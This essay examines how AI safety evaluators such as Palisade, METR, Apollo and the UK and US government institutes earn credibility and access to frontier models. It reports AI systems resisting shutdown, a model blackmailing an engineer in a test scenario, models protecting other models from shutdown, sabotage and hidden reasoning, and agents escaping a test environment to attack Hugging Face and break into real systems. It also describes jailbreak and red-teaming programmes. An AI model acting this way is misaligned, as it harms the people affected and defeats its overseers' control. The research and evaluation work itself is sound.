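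Palisade replied with more experiments, testing 13 models with progressively clearer instructions to allow shutdown. Without any such instruction, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. A plain instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to accept shutdown even if that interrupted its task, and 2 per cent when told that this instruction took priority over every other.

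On these numbers, ambiguity can explain most of what o3 and GPT-5 did, but it explains Grok 4's behaviour poorly, because that model had been told exactly what to do if the two instructions conflicted. In a thread on X, quoted by The Week, Palisade said that the lack of robust explanations for such behaviour was "not ideal". It also noted that finishing the task was often models' stated reason for disabling the script.

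Anthropic faced a different complaint, that its scenario was contrived, but it had largely said so itself. Quartz quoted the safety report's explanation that the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. After the June study, Anthropic again stressed that models turned to harmful actions when the researchers had closed off the ethical ones, and it released its methods so that others could try to replicate the results. A press office can help to get such caveats into the first stories, whereas Palisade's clarifications came after the headlines.

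#### Which finding people believed

Anthropic had a clear advantage in credibility because it reported something bad about its own product, and people usually trust an admission more than an accusation. Palisade exists partly to warn about dangerous AI, so a sceptic can treat its results the way the Canadian analysts treated reports from advocacy groups. But Anthropic's admission was not entirely against its interests, since the company presents itself as the safety-minded lab, and a story about its model scheming also suggests that the model is powerful.

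Peter Salib, a law professor, took the lab's results seriously, describing rogue AI in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025) as a worry that had mostly belonged to science fiction until Anthropic published its research. Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts many arguments about AI catastrophe, accepted that both findings gave some evidence of resistance to shutdown in some situations. He spent most of his discussion on Palisade's paper because he considered it the most comprehensive assessment available.

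Thorstad had four reasons for not concluding much more from Palisade's study. The task involved no catastrophe or even significant harm; it was one study of one task; most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4; and the DeepMind researchers had made the behaviour disappear with clearer instructions. None of these reasons concerns Palisade's size or reputation, and the first applies equally to Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Being a small group does not seem to have hurt Palisade's credibility with a reader who had time to go through the methods.

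The subject may explain the coverage better than the source does. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that University of California researchers had found AI models acting to protect other models from shutdown, and that the researchers suggested something like "AI solidarity" might be involved. A non-profit, a frontier lab and a university had now all made news with findings about AI models acting to prevent shutdown. The press wrote more about other AI risks, but a model that blackmails an engineer makes a good story for both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious uses of AI, and left-leaning ones about social, economic and environmental harm.

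The Journalist's Resource cites an analysis of more than 14,000 psychology papers in which those with more media coverage were less likely to replicate. Reporters like surprising results, which are wrong more often. Coverage of an AI safety group is therefore very weak evidence of whether its work is sound, and weak evidence of whether the reporter thought so.

### METR's graph

The paper behind METR's well-known chart used 170 tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six of them take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR timed paid engineers on the longer tasks, then had each model attempt the tasks and fitted a curve showing how the model's success rate fell as the human working time rose. The time horizon is the human working time at which, according to the curve, the model succeeds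 half the time.

If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls. Take a model with a horizon of four hours and a *b* of 1. It would succeed on 50 per cent of four-hour tasks, 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. The four hours are human time, and the model itself might finish in ten minutes. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, which gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale.

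People who forecast AI progress rely heavily on this line. In *Against the METR graph*, a critique published by the newsletter Transformer, Witkin quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. He also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, describing it as many people's first introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal. Researchers and businesspeople repeatedly posted screenshots of it on X, and publications including Transformer cited it regularly.

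#### The human times

Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing from the graph. His most serious criticism is about the human times, since an error there changes every model's score. METR recruited engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and Witkin estimates that it had only about three successful attempts per task. METR paid the engineers by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also offered bonuses for success and for being the fastest. Many did not know the type of problem well. When METR compared such engineers with its own staff on problems from METR's code, the staff were five to 18 times faster.

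METR responds in the paper that the trend holds even if all the times are wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic supports this, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the predicted dates would move by roughly two years and the slope would stay the same.

Witkin replies that the errors probably differ between short and long tasks. Expertise can't save much time on a one-minute task, but it might save most of a day on a long one. Suppose the one-minute tasks are timed correctly, but tasks listed at eight hours would take a real expert only one hour. Progress measured as 8.9 doublings, from one minute to eight hours, would really be 5.9 doublings, from one minute to one hour. The true doubling time would then be about ten and a half months rather than seven. This is a significant change, and METR's published margins of error would not account for it, because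 they leave out uncertainty about the human times. Growth would still be exponential, so the example falls well short of supporting Witkin's conclusion that nobody can learn anything from the graph.

He also points out that about a third of the tasks in the main set had public solutions, which the models may have seen in training, and that the tasks were tidier than real work. A computer could score the answers, single mistakes rarely mattered, and nothing changed unless the model changed it. On the messier half of the longer tasks, no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time. That figure is for models from early 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones, but the general point about tidy tasks still holds.

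#### What METR said about its limits

Witkin took most of this evidence from METR's own papers. METR had listed how its tasks were unrealistic, scored the tasks for messiness, and published the comparison with its own staff. He credits METR for this but objects to how it promoted the result, because the summary on its website referred simply to the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR did not comment before his article appeared.

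In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, published a list of the measure's limitations, including that the horizon does not show how long an AI can work on its own and that the estimates for individual models are very uncertain. The next month METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error from six to 98 hours. METR called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all of the tasks. People who saw only the dot in a screenshot would not have seen the margin of error or these caveats.

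Readers who replied to Witkin mostly defended the trend. One agreed with much of the critique but thought the exact hours hardly mattered as long as the trend line stayed straight. Another pointed out that METR had since looked for similar trends outside software, and asked Witkin to write down testable predictions.

So many people trusted the graph surely in part because METR had measured something that others only argued about. Witkin has a less flattering explanation, that the graph made what AI researchers already believed look rigorous. Similarly, the Spanish mayors in the experiment acted more often on advice from their own political side. Both explanations could be true, and neither depends on having a large staff.

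### AI 2027 and the MIT report

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had an even smaller organisation behind it. Its five authors wrote a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and soon exceed human control. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and was known for criticising it. He discussed the scenario on Ross Douthat's New York Times podcast. When Douthat interviewed the US vice-president, JD Vance, that May, Vance said he had read the paper. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if it became dangerous, and Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. This small group got a senior politician to read its forecast, which most large organisations don't manage, but there's little sign that it changed his policy.

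The opposite case is a report with thin evidence and a famous institution's name. In July 2025 NANDA, a small project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*. The report, which had four authors, stated that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The press called it "the MIT report" or "an MIT study", and financial journalists linked it to a fall in technology shares that August.

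The authors interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 managers at four conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted a specialised AI tool as a success if users or executives said it had produced a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. They acknowledged that their figures came from interviews rather than company accounts and were only "directionally accurate". If the 5 per cent who succeeded came from the 52 organisations, that would be two or three of them. Even with a random sample, which this was not, the true share could then have been anywhere from about 2 to 16 per cent. NANDA also had an interest in the answer, because it develops ways for AI agents to work together and recommended agents that learn and remember as the solution.

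It is hard to say how much of the attention was due to MIT's name, because the number was also easy to remember and appeared just as investors were starting to worry about an AI bubble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged that worry the same month. But four consultants without MIT's name would probably have struggled to get as much coverage for the same 52 interviews. If so, that fits the idea that prestige matters most when reporters are choosing what to write about. It also means that a very small team can benefit from the reputation of a large institution, which METR and Palisade could not do.

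The best-known version of the finding, that 95 per cent of company AI pilots fail, does not follow from the report's own breakdown. According to the report, 60 per cent of organisations had considered a specialised tool, 20 per cent had piloted one, and 5 per cent had put one into full use. On those figures, a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. The report's summary encouraged the misreading by describing 5 per cent of pilots as successful, but reporters could have noticed the problem by comparing the two passages.

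## METR and the small research groups that were not let in

Frontier labs decide who tests a model before release and who sees how it was trained, so they can prevent a finding about AI risk from being made, whereas journalists and officials can only ignore one. Several small groups have had early access for years, so labs probably don't choose testers mainly by size. Other groups that are no bigger test the same models after release, as ordinary customers. Headcount can't explain that difference, so comparing these groups is a good way to look for what does. The comparison is loose because labs don't publish the names of the groups they turn down, and some groups may never have asked for access.

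### Early access before money and staff

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years there as a researcher. According to Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral outside organisation should be developing tests of AI models. She also described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, and expected to push for safety more effectively from outside.

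She started alone, within the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small charity founded by Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI. The project became independent and took the name METR in December 2023. METR's job notice *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* dates its first informal evaluations with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2022, when it was still a small project within ARC. By March 2024 it had 20 employees. Its first very large grant came that October, when the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts its share at about $17 million. Two leading labs had therefore given METR access well before it had much money or staff.

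OpenAI approached Barnes's group as part of a wider programme in which outsiders tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The group tested whether the model could earn money, obtain computers and copy itself onto them without human help. The group found GPT-4 bad at this, but its access was limited. It had neither the final version nor the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the relevant skills). *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the group's warning that it would need both to judge the released model reliably.

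Some people nonetheless came to think of METR as the labs' auditor. METR responded that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything. In a 2024 interview with Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes said that METR had no power to tell labs what to do, had done its evaluations under non-disclosure agreements, and needed a lab's permission to publish what it learned. METR would not necessarily tell the public if a lab was doing something bad.

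METR tried to limit its financial ties. It required staff to sell any stake in companies that build the kind of system it tests, and Barnes had sold all her OpenAI shares by the end of 2023. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. METR takes no such payment, but in an online post Barnes listed its free access to labs' models among its conflicting incentives. She noted that several labs provide this access even when METR is not evaluating anything for them. METR also uses the access for its general research and engineering, so losing a lab's favour would disrupt that work as well as its evaluations.

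### Reviewing the labs' own arguments

By 2025 METR was also checking the labs' arguments that their models were safe, which requires information that testing the models can't provide. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the assurance checklist it used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The checklist sets out assumptions about how the lab built the model, and the lab confirms or denies each one.

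A similar checklist proved useful that autumn at Anthropic. The company had written a report on the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by corrupting safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. Anthropic judged the risk very low. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, and samples of test data.

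One item on the checklist concerned the reasoning that models write out before they answer. If a lab penalises a model whenever this text mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and keep cheating. Anthropic first answered that its training had involved a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might well have left the mistake uncorrected if no outsider had asked.

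There was a lot METR could not check. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to find out whether any answers were misleading, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, although it thought Anthropic was overconfident in places. It worried most that Opus 4 might recognise a test, or pursue a bad goal, without writing anything that revealed this. The non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, and Anthropic changed nothing. An earlier draft had listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others in the meantime. This is how a review ought to work, but the public got a milder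 document than METR first wrote.

METR handled this differently in May 2026, when it reviewed part of a later Anthropic report. In that part, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR published both its original review and an updated one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections, and recommended the original to readers.

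That review was much harsher. Some of Anthropic's evidence came from an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR had good reason to distrust people's impressions of AI tools. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it was speeding them up.

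METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. An organisation of about 30 people had publicly told a leading lab that part of its case for safety was inadequate.

### Two investigations on different terms

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another small non-profit, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited their analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after six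 days on OpenAI's premises. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when the data proved insufficient.

The investigators had a fixed list of seven questions. They couldn't run the model mainly responsible for the incident, which OpenAI said was off limits to its own researchers too. They used AI to read the transcripts, and mostly relied on a model that had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000 at list prices, or about 5 per cent of METR's budget for 2025.

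Readers disagreed about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One argued that it was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse access next time. Another accepted that the inquiry was limited but thought it much better than having only OpenAI's account. METR stated that, apart from the removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is reassuring about the text, but it doesn't cover the weeks that METR was not allowed to examine.

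Anthropic offered more. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September it signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

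METR's involvement helped uncover a fourth incident before METR began its investigation. Anthropic found the incident in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a batch that its earlier search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### What got METR in

METR's contacts at the labs are the obvious explanation for its access, though such contacts can't be essential. Barnes had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and Christiano was well known at OpenAI when it chose outsiders to test GPT-4. But Marius Hobbhahn had not worked at a frontier lab before he founded Apollo Research in 2023, and Apollo still tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Contacts can also hurt a group's credibility. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, cited Barnes's time at OpenAI as a reason to doubt whether METR was in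 a position to test OpenAI's models.

METR could also run evaluations that the labs wanted. Barnes told Filan that labs tended to ask for them, and that METR did some as practice while it was still working out what to measure. University researchers were an unlikely alternative because, as Barnes saw it, building a good test is tedious and a mediocre one gets a fair share of the academic credit. She also thought METR found it easier than academics did to get funding to pay large numbers of people to attempt tasks.

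Barnes compared large and small AI labs. She said Google already had teams for security and for monitoring products, which a smaller company would have to build from nothing, but Anthropic or OpenAI might find it easier to do involved scientific work on a particular capability. If she is right, an evaluator of 20 people would also find the scientific work easier but lack such teams, and in 2022 the labs were short of the scientific work.

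However, small groups lack the equipment for some of the science. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations besides the major labs had the infrastructure. The reviewers' advice still changed the final experiments.

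Willingness to keep secrets is close to a formal requirement for testers. Contract excerpts published by OpenAI treat both the outputs of an unreleased model and the terms of the contract as confidential. Testers need OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and OpenAI says it uses this step to check confidentiality and accuracy. A campaign group that exists to warn the public could hardly sign such a contract, and a university whose students need publications might hesitate.

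METR has organised itself around confidentiality terms. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. During the review of Anthropic's sabotage report, most of METR's staff could not see the material at first.

METR has also been restrained in what it says publicly about companies. Barnes told Filan that it was "not an advocacy group" and did not give opinions on how much it liked different labs. She compared its role to measuring the air quality in a chicken barn, rather than writing angry letters or filming undercover. She is less restrained about the risks of AI. In *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, she called herself an expert "telling you you should freak out". She had also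 told Henshall that the best solution would be to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the dangers better. METR did not lose its access over any of this, so labs appear to tolerate general alarm about AI from an evaluator that is careful about what it says of them.

AI companies have also tolerated some specific criticism. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied internal models for the report. Anthropic gave METR its widest access four months after the harsh review of May 2026. In 2025 Apollo advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published the advice in its safety report and continued to give Apollo early access.

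But METR has agreed with the main conclusion of every Anthropic risk report it has reviewed, including the one on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Apollo's advice was about an early version that Anthropic later changed. An evaluator would test a lab's tolerance more by saying that a finished model with a launch date was too dangerous to sell.

In 2024, METR admitted that it could not promise thorough tests for every top lab at short notice. But it thought that labs' willingness to share access and information limited their use of outsiders more than its own capacity or expertise did. It thought this was especially true of jobs that take little labour, such as commenting on a lab's safety policy, going through a checklist, or placing one METR employee inside the lab to observe. METR was not a neutral judge, but later events support its view. Checklists and reviews of that kind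 began in 2025, once labs agreed to them, and needed only a few people.

Capacity also mattered. Barnes told Wiblin in February 2025 that METR was "super starved for talent" and could not do some basic things that were obviously worthwhile. The job notice offered between $286,000 and $503,000 a year. Ten people in the middle of that range would cost nearly $4 million, almost half of METR's 2025 budget. The two statements are compatible if a lab's willingness decides who gets in, and staff and money decide how much an evaluator can do once inside. If so, doubling METR's budget in 2022 would have paid for more testing but probably would not have got METR invited any earlier.

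### What outsiders can test without an invitation

Palisade Research ran its shutdown tests on models that anyone could pay to use. This kind of testing can also lead a lab to change its product. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when somebody made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, which has funded FAR.AI's work, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A funder has an interest in making the work it funded look effective, but repeating the test requires no special access.

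Other questions need the lab's cooperation.

| Question | Using the public product | What the lab would have to share |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model help with a harmful request? | Yes | Nothing |
| What could it do without its safeguards? | Only by getting round them | A version without safeguards |
| Does it reason about deceiving its testers? | Partly, from its answers and any reasoning on display | Its full written reasoning |
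| Did training teach it to hide its reasoning? | No | Training records and interviews with staff |
| What can the lab's unreleased models do? | No | Access to those models |
| Would the lab notice an agent misbehaving? | No | Monitoring records |

Barnes argues that uninvited testing is valuable because once a lab sells access to a model, outside experts can examine it and warn of dangers, and the lab can still withdraw it. Like Apollo, she worries about models that only the lab's staff are using. She told Wiblin that tests that delay a release could therefore do harm if the lab keeps building stronger models in private while the public waits. The argument doesn't work for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw those.

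#### A safe harbour for researchers

Outside researchers often have to bypass a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, but labs' terms of use generally forbid this. Researchers who try may lose their accounts or, in theory, be sued. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator would produce close copies of film stills.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, including Southen, proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They asked labs to make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test a lab's models in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws to the lab. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those researchers' accounts, since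 without an account they can't continue testing even if they are protected from lawsuits.

A researcher who asks a model for help with a weapon looks the same to the lab as a criminal who does, so a blanket promise to leave such accounts alone would protect both. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that labs could set up a proper appeals process for suspended accounts. Vouching solves the lab's problem, but it makes access depend on standing again, since a researcher at a known university would get approval more easily than someone working alone.

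Several labs already gave selected researchers access or free credit. Longpre and colleagues considered these programmes a poor substitute, because the lab chose who took part and could favour people whose findings it expected to like. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

A year later Longpre and a larger group, including software security specialists, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They pointed out that software companies have long had ways to receive reports of security flaws from strangers, while AI companies had little like this for problems such as dangerous advice or leaked personal data. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programmes that cover all such flaws and protect the people who report them, and a shared system for passing reports on. Passing reports on is important because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards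 often works on another's.

The form might help unknown groups the most. If a report states the model version, the prompts and how often the flaw appeared, the lab can reproduce the result in an afternoon without relying on the sender's reputation. Reputation would still affect which reports staff read first, as it seems to with journalists, but it would matter less afterwards.

The labs made some concessions. OpenAI extended its safe harbour for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offered rewards of up to $25,000 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. These programmes pay for the flaws that the lab wants to hear about, and OpenAI required participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement for its reward for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Researchers got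 no help from American copyright law either. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for this kind of research, largely because the obstacle was the companies' control over accounts.

These changes made testing a released model less risky for the tester, which is useful to an academic with a good idea. They did not give uninvited groups early access, so the lower rows of the table stay the same.

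### Time, money and goodwill

Even invited testers often can't test a model properly. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that they now get days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get. Testers frequently share a single connection to the model, with capped usage.

A cap on runs matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, and the cap allows a tester 200 runs a day. After three days, the tester has a 45 per cent chance of having seen the behaviour. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 runs, or 15 days. A larger staff would not improve these odds, since the lab sets both the cap and the deadline.

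Money does make a difference for some tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about them on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test built on 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly an eighth to a quarter of METR's 2025 budget. A frontier lab or a large consulting firm could easily afford this. One lab dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet.

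Labs also have more reason than they once did to be selective about testers. All four incidents that METR is investigating at Anthropic occurred in tests built by one outside partner, in environments that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company lifted the pause at the end of August and introduced new rules for outside testers, who must now meet set requirements before they run an unreleased model without its cyber safeguards. The rules are sensible, but like other security requirements, they are hardest for small groups to meet, so they could favour larger evaluators even if no lab prefers size for its own sake.

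Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced most of the practical limits on testers, including short testing windows and limited access, to labs letting them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator that depends on an invitation is badly placed to demand more time, let alone publish something the lab would hate. Leahy made the same point about METR in 2024, and Barnes largely accepted it. She told Henshall it would be better if governments required developers to give organisations like METR access.

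## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States set up their own evaluators rather than passing the kind of law Barnes wanted, and the labs began voluntarily giving them access. Unlike METR and Apollo, these institutes have state backing.

### Origins and changes of name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the science ministry, started in spring 2023 as a task force of officials, modelled on the unit that had handled Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. That November the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. It took its current name in February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an AISI paper, describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how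 safe these systems are. AISI tests whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or attack computer networks, whether they can manipulate people or escape human oversight, and how well their safeguards hold up.

The American institute began at almost the same time. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promising that the two would work "in lockstep". Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser at the US institute, described its early months in an interview with the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models*). The institute grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI and opened in February 2024, with a mandate to write guidelines, do research and test models before release. It concentrated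 on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop more AI.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI.

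Neither institute is a regulator. Knight counted ten such bodies around the world in 2025, and only the European Union's AI Office had regulatory powers.

### From promises to agreements

Sunak met the labs' chief executives in spring 2023, invited them to the summit and got each of them to agree. In June, when the task force was about a month old, he told London Tech Week that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would offer Britain early access to their models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At Bletchley he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to test new models together before release.

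Nobody published the terms, so it is unclear what the labs had committed to. AISI later wrote that 11 countries and the leading labs had agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, which a lab could do without sharing an unreleased model.

Politico reported in spring 2024 that the arrangement was failing. According to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, Politico found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

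Politico may have been wrong about some of this. One person who followed the dispute heard privately, from people at AISI and at one of the labs, that DeepMind was not the only lab sharing models. This is hearsay, but AISI would have found it difficult to correct the story in public because the labs are secretive about unreleased models.

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the US institute, covering access to their models before and after release (Communications of the ACM, *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*). Later that year the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, each before its release. The UK institute, AISI, tested 16 models in its first year (Hersey, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, 2024).

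By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the new administration's priorities. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. In November, OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, about a week before launch.

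### Why the labs agreed

The institutes' size explains little of this. The labs made their first promises to a task force that had barely begun work. By Knight's account, the American institute was slow to get going and started with the researcher Paul Christiano, a director and a few others. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it six months after it opened. AISI described its team that year as one of the largest of its kind in the world, yet it had reportedly struggled to get models from those two labs.

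Political pressure fits the early events better. A prime minister had asked the chief executives in person, while governments were deciding how to regulate their companies. Labs also have the most reason to please the government with the most power over them, and the reported pattern in 2024 followed geography, with the London lab sharing its models with the British institute and Meta preferring the American one.

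Contacts may also have helped. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, gave the American institute the same kind of link to the labs that METR had. The British officials gave Hersey a different explanation, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because AISI was "world leading", but they had reason to prefer a flattering one.

The labs also got free security work. The law firm Burges Salmon says CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's tool for carrying out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, they let an attacker take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI had given it versions of the models that comply with every request, along with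 the written reasoning of the system that monitors users for dangerous requests.

Of everything the government institutes contribute, a private group would find classified knowledge hardest to match. AISI argues that working out how an AI model could lead to a real attack often requires highly sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. For instance, knowing where past weapons programmes got stuck helps testers judge whether a model's advice on a biological weapon is dangerous. CAISI can call on experts from across the government, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

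It is unclear how much this knowledge has affected access. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined conventional software flaws with a way of hijacking AI agents, and private security researchers can find and use both. The order of events suggests that the institutes' political standing won them their first promises of access, and that their useful results then gave the labs a reason to keep providing it. But AISI was growing throughout, and the labs have published little about their reasons, so the other explanations remain possible.

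### The test on AISI's hardest network

AISI tests hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. A model is given a goal and must plan the attack, carry out many steps in sequence and recover from its mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI had deliberately left a way in. AISI said at the time that it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

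AISI spent the next months building harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* that it wanted to learn whether a model could find a route into a network where nobody had planted one. Designing, building and securing the range took five months. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviewed the design.

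AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

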